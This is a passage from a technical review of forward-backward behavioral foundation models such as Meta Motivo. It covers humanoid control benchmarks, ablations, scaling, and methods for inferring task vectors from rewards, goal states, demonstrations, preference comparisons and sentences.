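The results for poses are similarly uneven. The base model reached 12 standing or crouching poses every time, but almost always failed on another 12 in which the body lies, sits or supports itself on the ground. Its success rate was zero on ten of these, while TD3 reached all 12 every time. Yet the base model earned about 70% of TD3's return on rewards for sitting and lying down. It seems able to get down to the ground but not to arrange its limbs into a particular pose.

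Meta Motivo is best at copying motions. The base model copied 83% of both training and test clips to the end, so it did not just memorize the training clips. But the test clips come from the same collections, so they are a weak test of generalization. The model copied about 95% of the clips from the KIT collection, which last 8 seconds on average, but only 27% of the dance clips used in training, which average almost a minute and give it many more chances to drift away from the motion.

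Goal-TD3, an agent trained only to reach goal poses, copied 91% of test clips, but it can't optimize a reward. ASE, which accepts all three kinds of task, earned a return of 106 on the reward tasks, compared with 152 for the base model. ASE reached 22% of the goal poses and copied 40% of the test clips. Human raters found the base model's movements more natural than TD3's in most comparisons.

### Combining and varying behaviors

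Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested nine rewards that combine walking forward with an arm position. The agent had to find a compromise, since walking rewards movement while standing with raised arms rewards staying still. The base model earned 74% of TD3's return on these tasks, compared with an average of 61% on the original ones.

A user can also blend behaviors without writing a combined reward. Averaging the task vectors for two rewards often produced a policy that did both, such as running with the left hand up, and changing the weights changed the behavior smoothly. This is plausible because the standard formula for task inference is linear in the reward, so a weighted average of two task vectors represents the same weighted average of their rewards. Tirinzoni and colleagues assessed these blends by watching videos and give no scores.

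Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned behaviors beyond the training clips. When they ran policies for random task vectors, the resulting motions were more varied than those of ASE or CALM. Many were also further from their closest training clip. They take this as evidence that the agent had learned such behaviors. That may be true, but a clumsy motion would also be far from every clip, so distance alone doesn't show that the extra behaviors are useful.

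### Running time compared with planning

Planning can produce better behavior than the base model, but takes much longer. MPPI, a planning method, simulates many action sequences before each step and keeps improving the best ones. With access to the exact simulator and reward, it earned an average return of 179, about 18% more than the base model, but needed at least 30 minutes to produce a 10-second episode.

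The base model needed 12 seconds, of which it spent about 7 computing the reward of stored states, 3 computing the task vector and 2 running the policy. A second episode of the same task would take only the 2 seconds for running the policy. The large model, which does no planning, matched the planner with an average return of 180.

The comparison favors planning in one respect, because a real robot has no exact simulator of itself. When MPPI used a learned model of the body instead, it got only 3% of TD3's return on nine standing and walking tasks. Diffuser, a planner that generates likely trajectories, did better, with an average return of 85 across all the rewards, but it took about 5 hours per episode.

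These times leave out pretraining, which requires 30 million steps of experience. A TD3 agent used the same amount to learn one reward or pose. For two or more tasks, pretraining therefore requires less experience than training a TD3 agent on each, but the scores are lower.

### Which parts of the method matter

Tirinzoni and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FB-CPR to see what each contributed. When they removed F·z from the actor loss, the actor learned to imitate the clips using only the critic. It scored lower on both reward tasks and motion copying. Forward-backward learning therefore does more than provide task vectors for the clips, and practicing other tasks also seems to help the agent copy motions.

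Giving the discriminator only the state, without the task vector, made the humanoid worse at copying motions but had little effect on the rewards it earned. On a simulated two-legged walker, the same change raised the normalized return on unseen rewards from 71% to 77%. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that visiting the same states was enough for the walker because its demonstrations were clean and similar, whereas the human clips are much more varied. Giving the discriminator the task vector therefore matters most when the data contain many different behaviors.

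The mix of training tasks also matters. Training only on task vectors from clips lowered reward scores without improving motion copying, while training only on random vectors lowered scores on both. With a sensible mix, increasing the task vectors' dimension improved performance up to about 128 or 256. With 32 or 64 dimensions, the agent never learned the hardest behaviors, such as cartwheels and backflips. With 512, B collapsed, probably because F and the batches were too small for so many features.

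The experiment most relevant to someone with a large dataset compared online and offline training. Tirinzoni and colleagues saved all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected and trained a new agent on them offline, using the advantage weighting from *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*. The offline agent took the same number of gradient steps but did much worse on rewards and motion copying. Poor coverage can't fully explain this, since the same data had produced a good agent online. But the offline agent had neither the discriminator nor the chance to test its own actions, and we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

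The discriminator is still needed when the clips include actions. In another test, Tirinzoni and colleagues used a trained agent to add actions to the clips, then replaced the discriminator with direct imitation of those actions. Scores fell on both reward tasks and motion copying.

FB-CPR also had an advantage when a four-legged agent had to reach target locations in two mazes. The data were short recordings of successful movements. FB-CPR succeeded 90% of the time in the medium maze and 53% in the large one, compared with 67% and 28% for offline training with advantage weighting. With plain online training, the agent never reached a target.

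### Larger networks and more clips

More clips helped larger networks most. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained models with about half, the same and twice the compute of the base model, using between 6.25% and 100% of the clips. The largest model copied motions significantly better than the base model when both were trained on all the clips.

According to Meta, F, the actor and the critic in the 288-million-parameter model each have 12 main blocks of 2,048 units, with connections that let signals skip a block. In the base model, they have two layers of 1,024 units. B is the same small network in both models, with one hidden layer of 256 units. Since B gained no capacity to describe rewards in more detail, the improvement from 61% to 72% on rewards probably comes mostly from better predictions and control. Tirinzoni and colleagues don't report how much the large model's scores vary between training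 runs.

Meta released all five base models and the large one, along with the experience each agent collected, so users can compute task vectors without gathering new data. The license prohibits commercial use. *Add full FB-CPR training code* (Miffyli, 2025) recommends an A100 GPU or better for training a model from scratch and warns that training can otherwise be very slow.

### Where the agent reaches its limits

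Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the agent struggles with tasks far from the motion-capture data, especially movements on the ground. Its crawling and pose scores confirm this. It also sometimes moves unnaturally, particularly when falling or standing. Meta describes the model as surprisingly robust to changes in gravity, wind and direct pushes, but gives no measurements.

Meta Motivo can't handle tasks that involve objects or navigation, because its state describes only the agent's own body. For example, a reward for approaching a door can't be computed from joint angles and velocities. Adding vision or object positions to the state would let users specify such tasks, but Tirinzoni and colleagues expect that the agent might then need planning or further learning at test time.

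The method also depends on motion capture data, which is expensive to collect. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest learning from ordinary videos of people instead, which would provide far more variety. For now, the choice of motion clips determines much of what the agent can do well.

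## Giving the agent a task as reward labels

Meta Motivo's scores on reward tasks depend partly on how a program turns reward labels into a task vector after training. This step takes seconds and leaves the networks unchanged, but a poor task vector can make a capable agent score poorly.

### From labels to a task vector

The user writes the reward as a function of the state. A program then does the following:

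1. It draws N states from the training data.
2. It computes the reward of each one.
3. It multiplies each state's backward vector B(s) by its reward and averages the results to get z.
4. It scales z to length √d, the length that the agent saw in training.
5. It runs the policy for z.

In their 2023 tests, Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labels per task, except in the maze, where they computed z directly from a known goal.

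The labelled states should follow the same distribution as the data that trained F and B, because the formula is an average over that distribution. If a state is twice as common among the labels as in the training data, its reward gets twice the weight it should. When the reward is a known function, it can simply be evaluated on the training states, which avoids this problem. If the environment only reveals rewards as the agent acts, Touati and Ollivier say the exploration policy has to run again to collect labels. They also suggest training a reward model, a network that predicts the reward, on labels from any source and applying it to the training states. This works only if the model is accurate on those states.

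### The projected reward

Averaging reward times B is closely related to linear regression. Suppose we want weights w that bring B(s)·w as close as possible to r(s), in squared error on the data. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]\,w=\mathbb{E}[rB]=z_r$$

The task vector is therefore the least-squares solution multiplied by the covariance of B. Training keeps that covariance near the identity, so w and z_r are nearly equal. The fitted reward is the projected reward:

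$$r_B(s)=B(s)\cdot\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1}z_r$$

As before, the agent optimizes r_B instead of r and loses whatever the features can't express.

Regression also works when the labelled states come from a different distribution than the training data. If the features can express the reward, any sufficiently varied set of labelled states gives the same w. Multiplying w by the feature covariance of the training data, which can be computed without labels, then gives z. If the features can't express the reward, the choice of labelled states affects the result, because the fit will be most accurate where labels are most common.

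The length of z before scaling shows how much of the reward the features express. When the covariance is the identity, this share is the squared length of z divided by the average squared reward. Sampling noise adds about d/N to the ratio. With 50 dimensions and 10,000 labels, that is only 0.5%. With 100 labels it is 50%, so at least a third of the squared length of z would be noise. Scaling hides this problem because it gives every z the same length. If z is almost pure noise, the agent then pursues a random task.

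### When the best fit ranks states wrongly

A least-squares fit can have a small error on most states and still give the best state a low rating. Suppose the agent has one feature. There are 90 ordinary states with feature 1 and reward 1, and one best state with feature 0.5 and reward 10. Least squares gives

$$z=\frac{90\times 1\times 1+0.5\times 10}{90\times 1^2+0.5^2}=\frac{95}{90.25}\approx 1.05$$

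| States | Feature | Given reward | Rating with z = 1.05 | Rating with z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | −1 |
| 1 best | 0.5 | 10 | 0.53 | −0.5 |

Least squares gives the feature the wrong sign, so every ordinary state ranks above the best one. Setting z = −1 raises the total squared error from 90 to 470 but ranks the best state first, which shows that the feature contains the information the agent needs.

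In this example, subtracting the average reward from every label fixes the problem. The ordinary states then have a reward of about −0.1 and the best state has 8.9, and least squares gives a z of about −0.05. The user can do this in a task that never ends because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. The subtraction may help a real agent less, because the constant pattern is usually the strongest one in the successor measure and B may already contain it.

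Subtracting the average reward also doesn't fix every case. Suppose that 45 of the ordinary states have feature 0 and reward 0, the other 45 have feature 1 and reward 1, and the best state has feature −1 and reward 10. Least squares still gives a positive z of about 0.18 and ranks the best state last, because the difference between the two large groups outweighs the single best state.

### Fitting the order of the rewards

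Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose a method called BLS to reduce such errors. They start from a bound on the value the agent loses. Let r̂ be the reward that a task vector expresses, and assume that the policy for this vector is optimal for r̂. Let ΔM be the difference between this policy's discounted visits and those of the best policy for the true reward r. Then

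$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\max_s\sum_{s'}\left|\Delta M(s'\mid s)\right|\;\times\;\max_{s'}\left|\hat r(s')-r(s')\right|$$

The proof uses the fact that the agent's policy earns at least as much as the other policy under r̂. If it earns less under r, the shortfall must come from states where r and r̂ differ and which the two policies visit to different degrees.

A policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so the first factor is at most 2/(1−γ). Substituting this maximum gives Touati and Ollivier's earlier bound for the projected reward. The new bound shows that the loss is zero if the agent visits the right states, however inaccurate its reward values are. Least squares reduces only the reward error.

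Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so BLS relies on a rule of thumb: good policies spend more time in high-reward states. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and the remaining states N, and lowers the soft-margin loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sm}}(z)=\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\phi(s)\cdot z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\phi(s)\cdot z}$$

φ stands for the learned features, which for a forward-backward agent come from B. The lowest-rated states in G dominate the first term, which pushes their ratings up. The highest-rated states in N dominate the second term, which pushes their ratings down. In the first one-feature example, the loss is z/2 + log 90, so lowering it always pushes z towards negative values.

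The order of the rewards doesn't determine the best policy, however. In the three-state environment, a reward of 0 in A, −3 in B and 1 in C makes staying in A the best choice, because moving on is worth −2. If we change B's reward to −0.1, the order stays the same, but moving on is now worth 0.9. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the link between reward order and visits is an empirical observation. For this reason BLS also has a trust-region term, which keeps the new ratings near the least-squares ratings:

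$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{sm}}(z)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(\phi(s)\cdot z-\phi(s)\cdot z_{\text{LS}}\right)^2\right]$$

The weight λ controls how far BLS can move from the least-squares vector z_LS. If we ignore the rescaling of z, the minimum in the one-feature example is at about 1.05 − 0.25/λ, so BLS would rank the best state first only if λ were below about 0.24.

BLS starts from the least-squares vector and takes 500 gradient steps, rescaling z after each one. This takes less than 1.5 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. For tasks where only success is rewarded, G contains the states with the maximum reward, and a small λ works best. For rewards that vary over most states, G contains the 5% of states with the highest reward, and Tu and colleagues choose λ so that z turns by only about 18 degrees.

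### How much BLS improves existing agents

OGBench is a set of simulated maze and object-manipulation tasks that reward the agent only for success. When the agents received the body and object state as input, BLS raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward features and from 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA features. When they received images instead, the rates rose from 37.5% to 39.1% and from 35.7% to 39.8%, respectively. BLS also did better on average than ReLA and LoLA, two methods that adjust z by acting in the environment.

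With state inputs, the forward-backward features led TD-JEPA by 8 points under least squares, but this lead disappeared under BLS. A comparison of features that relies on least squares can therefore partly reflect how well least squares suits them.

Another test supports this more strongly. Tu and colleagues trained HILP, a method whose features reflect how many steps apart two states are. They varied the number of dimensions, kept the number of labels fixed, and measured success in a medium-sized maze.

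| Dimensions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

At 500 dimensions, the agent had policies that reached the goals about 80% of the time, but least squares rarely selected them, possibly because many of the extra features are nearly redundant, which makes the fitted weights sensitive to the choice of labelled states. Bendib and colleagues also saw scores fall as the number of dimensions grew, and traced this to the tasks used in training. Poor task inference can cause a similar fall, so a builder should rule it out before retraining.

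On 20 tasks with denser rewards and simple simulated bodies, BLS improved 18 when Tu and colleagues averaged scores over four kinds of features. With forward-backward features alone, it improved ten and made the other ten worse. The average score still rose from 553 to 599, but about 80% of that gain came from two point-mass tasks, loop and square, so someone with a forward-backward walker or quadruped should expect little change.

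BLS did better on Meta Motivo's humanoid, where it improved 42 of 45 reward tasks, with the largest gains in crawling and raising the arms. That count is relative to plain least squares, which is a weak baseline for this agent. Meta Motivo's published inference method instead uses the weighted average

$$z\propto\mathbb{E}\left[e^{10\,r(s)}\,r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

Exponential weighting gives a state with the maximum reward of 1 about 150 times the weight of a state with reward 0.5. The table compares ways of computing z on the five released base models.

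| Method | Normalized return |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 50% |
| Weighted average | 61% |
| Average of B over the best 5% of states | 61% |
| BLS, starting from least squares | 65% |
| BLS, starting from the weighted average | 70% |

The fairest comparison is between 61% and 70%. This gain requires no retraining and is almost as large as the one from Meta Motivo's 288-million-parameter model, which scored 72% with its standard inference. The method in the third row uses the reward values only to choose the best states, yet it does as well as the published formula.

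The main practical difficulty is choosing λ, which requires a few validation tasks. On OGBench, Tu and colleagues used 0.3 for forward-backward features with state inputs and 20 with images. The choice of G matters less. On the 20 simple-body tasks with TD-JEPA features, BLS beat least squares on average with every cutoff from the top 1% to the top 50%.

### Reweighting the data by the policy's visits

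Least squares gives more influence to states that are common in the data, even if a good policy would rarely visit them. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a point that moves around a ring-shaped area, where most of the data lie near the inner edge. In maps of three fitted rewards, the standard method blurred the shapes, while the paper's method, ZOL, recovered them more sharply.

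ZOL starts from the standard task vector and improves it by gradient ascent. For each candidate z, it estimates how much more often the policy would visit a state than the data do:

$$w_z(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[F(s_0,\pi_z(s_0),z)\right]\cdot B(s)$$

The expectation is over starting states. In the three-state environment, a third of the data falls in each state, so a policy that starts in B and stays there has a weight of 3 in B and 0 elsewhere. The weighted average of the rewards in the data is therefore the reward in B, which is what this policy earns at every step. ZOL subtracts the average reward, so that a constant bonus for staying alive doesn't favor doing nothing, and searches for the z with the highest weighted average. It needs some starting states but no new experience.

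If ZOL used these weights unchanged, its result would depend on the reward only through z_r. It would choose the z with the highest F(s₀,a,z)·z_r, which is the search that Touati and Ollivier suggested for rewards outside the training range. With exact F and B, z_r already maximizes this value, so ZOL can help only by compensating for errors in F and B or through its adjustments to the weights. ZOL makes the weights positive, scales them to average 1 and cuts off very large ones. It also penalizes weights far from 1 and task vectors far from the starting one.

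Asadulaev and colleagues report improvements on all 16 tasks they tried with simple bodies, with the average rising from 593 to 627. They list separate best settings for each task, although changing any one setting moved the average by less than 0.5%.

Their humanoid results are much less even. ZOL raised the return on 31 of 45 rewards and lowered it on 14. The average return rose by about 5 points out of 300, and more than 80% of the net gain came from a single task, raising one hand high while keeping the other low, where the return rose from 43 to 241. Returns fell on four of the five tasks with a hand at medium height, in one case from 258 to 160. The return on a wide split fell from 132 to 53.

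Tu and colleagues compared ZOL with BLS on OGBench, using forward-backward features for both. The table shows success rates for six of the nine task groups and the average over all nine. In the last two mazes, the agent has to combine parts of separate recordings to find a route.

| Task group | Least squares | ZOL | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene with several objects | 7.6% | 33.5% | 9.6% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 5.7% | 13.7% | 9.6% |
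| Medium maze | 77.5% | 84.5% | 88.8% |
| Large maze | 52.4% | 41.5% | 63.5% |
| Medium maze, separate recordings | 69.9% | 51.9% | 79.6% |
| Large maze, separate recordings | 51.5% | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| Average of all nine | 40.8% | 40.2% | 44.8% |

ZOL helped most with the scene and the puzzle, and it hurt in three of the four mazes shown. Its weights depend on predicting visits from the starting state onward, which may be too difficult when the route is long or no single recording covers all of it. Asadulaev and colleagues chose settings for each task and saw a rise from 69% to 73% in their own test on the medium maze with separate recordings, so ZOL seems less reliable with shared settings. BLS can also start from ZOL's vector, which gave 35.3% on the scene and an average of 44.3%. Both starting points are worth trying for object manipulation.

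### Checks before running the policy

A user can catch many bad task vectors without running the agent. The user first labels a fresh sample of states and computes the projected reward for each one. If the task vector came from least squares, the projected reward is r_B. If it came from another method, the user can put it in the same formula, then multiply the result by a positive number and add a constant, neither of which changes the ranking, to match the labels as closely as possible.

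The average error is easy to compute but can be misleading. In the first one-feature example, the average squared error is about 1, while the best state's rating is 9.5 too low. The user should therefore compute the error separately for the states with the highest rewards.

Ordinary states also dominate a rank correlation over the whole sample. A more informative measure is how often the projected reward ranks a state from the top 5% by given reward above one from the rest, over sampled pairs. Guessing would score 50%. In the example, comparing the best state with the ordinary ones gives 0% for least squares and 100% for a negative z.

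Rare high-reward states can also be missing from the labels. If one state in 10,000 earns a reward, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, which makes the task vector z zero. When the reward is a known function, the user can avoid this by labelling the entire dataset. At the speed reported for Meta Motivo, labelling 5 million states would take about six minutes. When labels are hard to get, the user can split them in half and compute a task vector from each half. If the two vectors point in clearly different directions, there are too few labels.

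BLS puts a dangerous state and an ordinary one into the same low-reward set, and its soft-margin loss has no term that keeps the dangerous one lower. In the three-state environment, the size of the penalty in B determined whether the agent should leave A. If the reward contains a rare penalty, the user should repeat the pair test with the lowest-reward states and compare the size of the projected penalty with the size they specified.

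## Giving the agent a task as a goal state, a demonstration, a preference or a sentence

Some tasks are easier to show or describe than to define with a reward function. Someone who wants a humanoid to sit cross-legged can point to a picture, but would struggle to write a reward for every arrangement of its limbs. Forward-backward agents accept goals, demonstrations, comparisons and sentences because a program can turn each into a task vector, usually through a reward that the user doesn't have to write.

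### A goal state

To send the agent to a state g, the program puts a reward there and nowhere else. If g makes up a share ρ(g) of the data and the reward is 1/ρ(g), the usual formula gives

$$z_g=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right]=\rho(g)\cdot\frac{1}{\rho(g)}\cdot B(g)=B(g)$$

The size of the reward doesn't matter because the program rescales z to length √d. In a continuous space, the same calculation works for a small region around g as long as B barely changes within it. Specifying a goal therefore takes one pass through B and no labelled states.

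The agent receives this reward at every step it spends in g, so the policy maximizes discounted time at the goal. Whether the agent stops there depends on the discount factor. Suppose one route reaches the goal on the next step but can't stop, while another takes three steps and then stays. With γ = 0.5, passing through is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, so the agent passes through. With γ = 0.98, a common value in training, staying is worth about 48, so the agent takes the slower route and stays.

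A pose is also only part of a state. A photograph shows joint angles, but B also needs velocities, so the user has to supply them. If they are zero, the goal is to hold the pose. If they are copied from the middle of a jump, the goal is a state that no body can hold, and the agent can at best pass through it repeatedly or stay in a similar state. Meta Motivo's benchmark scores reaching a pose separately from staying near it, and a builder who needs the agent to hold still should also measure both.

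In other ways a goal state specifies too much. Someone who wants a raised hand must also choose where the feet go, and can't use B(g) to mark the feet as irrelevant. The user can avoid this by averaging B over many recorded states with a raised hand, which amounts to rewarding all of them equally.

When B receives only the body's own state, as in Meta Motivo, a goal can't refer to objects. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) avoids this limit for a controller of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot by searching for task vectors in simulation based on their physical effects, instead of using F and B.

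Interpolating between task vectors is a convenient way to move between goals. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), which introduced that G1 controller, the vector halfway along the arc between two task vectors produced a recognizable in-between movement. *CrossBFM* uses interpolation to move humanoids smoothly from pose to pose. A controller given target joint angles tends to react to a sudden change of pose with large torques, and the robot often falls.

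### Four ways to imitate a demonstration

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states, sometimes with the actions. Pirotta and colleagues took several criteria from imitation learning and used each to choose z, leaving the networks unchanged.

Behavioral cloning looks for the policy most likely to have produced the recorded actions. For a forward-backward agent, this means gradient descent on the d numbers in z:

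$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(z)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_z(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

It is the only one of these criteria that needs actions, which rules out videos and motion capture.

Reward-based imitation puts a reward on the demonstrated states. The simplest version is the average of B that FB-CPR uses for its motion clips. The reward it implies can be enormous for states that are rare in the data. A regularized version divides a state's share of the demonstration by the sum of its shares in the demonstration and the data, so the reward never exceeds 1. With C = E[BBᵀ] over the training data and E_e for averages over the demonstration, the task vector becomes

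$$z=C\left(C+\mathbb{E}_e[BB^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}_e[B]$$

Both versions ignore the order of the states. In the three-state environment with one-hot vectors, suppose the demonstration goes from A to B to C and ends. The average over the states it reaches is (0, 1/2, 1/2), which is the task vector for a reward of 1.5 in both B and C, so an agent in B gains nothing by moving to C. This matters less for a moving body, because the state includes velocities that already show where it is heading. When the state doesn't show this, Pirotta and colleagues suggest training the backward representation on pairs of successive states.

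Feature matching takes order into account. It compares the features that the policy should encounter after each demonstrated state with the features that actually followed in the recording:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_t\left\|\,C\,F(s_t,z)-\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k B(s_{t+k+1})\right\|^2$$

Here F(s,z) is the forward vector for the action the policy takes in s. In the example, the recording contributes (0, 0, 1) after state B because it ends after one step in C. The predicted vector is (0, 0, 2) for a policy that moves on and (0, 2, 0) for one that stays, so moving on fits the recording better.

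Distribution matching compares visits to all states instead of discounted sums of features. For a forward-backward agent the two losses are nearly the same, since F·B contains nothing outside the features in B. Pirotta and colleagues also tried a version based on the Bellman equation, which checks one transition at a time and so doesn't need a long sum over the recording:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bell}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_t\left\|\,C\,F(s_t,z)-B(s_{t+1})-\gamma\,C\,\bar F(s_{t+1},z)\right\|^2$$

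The bar means that the gradient treats this term as fixed.

### What one demonstration is enough for

The experiments covered 21 tasks with a walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a maze. For each task, an expert agent trained on the task's reward supplied a single demonstration. The score is the imitator's return as a percentage of the expert's. The last two rows show conventional methods, which train a new policy for every demonstration.

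| Method | What it needs from the demonstration | Computation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning over z | States and actions | 1 minute | 68.2% |
| Average of B | States in any order | Under 5 seconds | 68.8% |
| Regularized average | States in any order | One pass through B | 68.5% |
| Feature matching | States in order | Gradient descent on z | 50.9% |
| Bellman version | Pairs of successive states | 4 minutes | 59.1% |
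| Moving goal | One recording in order | One pass through B per step | 76.6% |
| TD3-IL, reinforcement learning | States and actions | 7 hours | 70.0% |
| Behavioral cloning from scratch | States and actions | 3 hours | 30.9% |

Forward-backward imitation is roughly as good as the best conventional method here and thousands of times faster. It succeeds partly because one recording is often enough to identify a suitable existing policy, though it is too little to train one from scratch. On the walker, behavioral cloning earned 6% of the expert's return when it trained a new network on one recording, and 67% when it chose among existing policies.

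Feature matching did worse than a plain average, although it has the better theoretical motivation. The gap was mostly due to the maze, where feature matching scored 39%. The average is therefore the better first choice for someone with a demonstration.

The experiment favors the forward-backward agent in two ways. First, it used exploratory datasets, on which several conventional methods scored below 20%. Pirotta and colleagues found that these methods do much better when the data include expert behavior. Second, the demonstrators were agents maximizing a reward, which is what every policy π_z tries to do. A person demonstrating a task may not be maximizing any reward that B can express, and then the agent can't copy them exactly, however many demonstrations it gets.

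The demonstrator's dynamics may also differ from the agent's, for example if the robot carries a load. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) makes the choice of z robust to such differences.

### Following a motion with a moving window

A single task vector selects one fixed policy, which can't perform a dance whose steps call for different movements from the same position. The "moving goal" in the table solves this by changing the task vector at every step. At time t, the agent pursues the state that the demonstration reaches k steps later:

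$$z_t=B(s_{t+k})$$

Pirotta and colleagues used k = 10. Humanoid controllers usually add up B over a window of upcoming states and rescale the sum to length √d:

$$z_t\propto\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}B(s_i)$$

Meta Motivo's window covers eight states. The agent can visit the states within a window in any order, so a longer window should let it deviate more from the recording.

Pirotta and colleagues tested imitation on a demonstration that no policy could reproduce. It was a sequence of yoga poses for the walker that switched instantly to a new pose every 100 steps. The moving-goal method reached 49.5% of the possible score, about the same as Goal-TD3's 50.8%. A transformer that predicts actions from recorded trajectories reached 17.6%.

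*CrossBFM* provides evidence of how much detail about a pose B retains. It trained controllers for three humanoids to follow motions, giving some controllers the exact joint angles to copy and others only a task vector in BFM-Zero's format. In simulation, the controllers given task vectors had at most 0.025 radians more error per joint. For M3, one of the three humanoids, the average error was 11.6 degrees with task vectors and 10.2 degrees with joint angles. Because these controllers learned from an explicit tracking reward, the result is better evidence of what the vector contains than of how well a forward-backward policy would use it.

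The tracking formula advances the window at every time step, even if the agent has fallen behind, so an agent that stumbles soon receives targets it can't reach in time. It also provides no targets after the recording ends, and it copies only one recording, while averaging B can combine several. When Pirotta and colleagues started the agents from different positions than the expert, the moving goal lost its small lead over the other methods.

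### Comparing pairs of trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviors is better than to demonstrate a good one. The conventional approach trains a network to predict a reward from such comparisons, then trains a policy on that reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) obtains the task vector directly from the comparisons.

They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory segment depends on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features in B. Let b⁺ be the average of B over the preferred segment and b⁻ the average over the other one. If the covariance of B is the identity, the weights equal the task vector, and

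$$\Pr(\text{preferred segment wins})=\frac{e^{z\cdot b^+}}{e^{z\cdot b^+}+e^{z\cdot b^-}}$$

The program searches for the z that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is logistic regression with d unknowns, a much smaller problem than training a reward network. Before rescaling, any local optimum is also a global one.

In the three-state environment, suppose a person prefers a segment that stays in A to one that spends half its time in B and half in C. The difference b⁺ − b⁻ is (1, −1/2, −1/2), and fitting moves z in that direction. The person may have disliked only B, but the comparison counts equally against B and C. Distinguishing them requires another comparison, between B and C.

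Yang and colleagues tested two versions. One only searches for z, while the other then continues to train F, B and the policy around that vector, which makes the agent a specialist in one task and no longer zero-shot. A program that had access to the true rewards labeled 2,000 comparisons per task. The table shows average returns out of 1,000 on four tasks per body. The last column shows the returns of a standard forward-backward agent that received 10,000 reward labels.

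| Body | Best conventional preference method | Comparisons, search for z only | Comparisons with further training | Reward labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 | 386 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| Point mass | 338 | 69 | 571 | 399 |

(The 424 is the mean of the four task scores. The average printed in the paper, 345, doesn't match them.)

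For the cheetah and the quadruped, comparisons alone selected policies at least as good as those from reward labels. The walker lost about a quarter of its score, and the point mass almost never reached its goals. Yang and colleagues attribute the fully trained version's remaining failures to uneven data coverage. That version scored only 6 when the goal was the bottom right corner. Few recorded trajectories go there, so few comparisons provide information about it.

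Further training helped everywhere. On the walker, about an hour of it was enough to overtake the best conventional method. Fitting a reward network first and training with it gave worse results, such as 714 instead of 847 on the quadruped. In two walker tasks, the network's predicted rewards clustered near the middle of the range, so good and bad states received similar predictions.

The fully trained version also tolerated fewer and noisier answers. On the quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered its score by about 10%, and it still beat the conventional methods when a fifth of the answers were wrong. Its advantage was much smaller with human answers than with simulated ones, and the human tests are more informative because real people are less predictable than a program with random errors. It scored 89 against 75 for the better conventional method on one pen-turning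 dataset, 70 against 76 on another, and 71% against 70% on pressing a button.

### From a sentence to a behavior

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) turns a sentence into a task vector by first turning the sentence into a video. The method has three steps, called imagine, project and imitate.

1. A video model generates frames of the agent's body doing what the sentence describes. It combines a published encoder, which maps videos and text into a shared space, with a small network that learned to reconstruct the agent's own recordings from that space. Nobody has to write captions for the recordings.
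2. For each generated frame, the program finds the most similar recorded frame, using SigLIP, a published model for matching images and text. It compares short stacks of frames, since a single image doesn't show speed. It then looks up the body state stored with the matching frame.
3. The program averages B over the matched states and runs the policy for that vector.

The second step is necessary because generated frames can show impossible bodies and because B takes joint angles and velocities as input. The matched states may still not form a movement that the body can perform, in which case the policy gets as close to them as it can.

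The evaluation used 25 instructions, such as "do lunges" and "bunny hop", with a walker, a quadruped, a cheetah and a two-dimensional humanoid. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, judged whether each behavior matched the instruction better than the behavior of an agent rewarded for image-text similarity. RLZero won 104 of 125 comparisons, or 83%. GenRL, which uses a similar video model but trains a new policy for every instruction, won 96, or 77%. A gap of eight wins is too small to show that RLZero matches instructions better, but it was clearly faster, taking about 25 seconds per instruction compared with three to five hours for GenRL.

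The win rates are also poor evidence of absolute quality, because the reference agent was weak. Sikchi and colleagues report a second measure, on which RLZero averaged 295 and GenRL 246. But this measure rewards visits to the states matched in the second step, which is also RLZero's objective. If the video or the matching is wrong, an agent can score well while doing the wrong thing.

If the user already has a video, RLZero can skip the first step. Sikchi and colleagues tested this with 17 clips from YouTube and video generators, including a karate kick and a cat doing a handstand. RLZero beat SMODICE, a conventional imitation method, in 40 of 50 comparisons on the two-dimensional humanoid and in all 35 on the three-dimensional one. It lost most comparisons on a backflip and on the downward-facing dog, a yoga pose.

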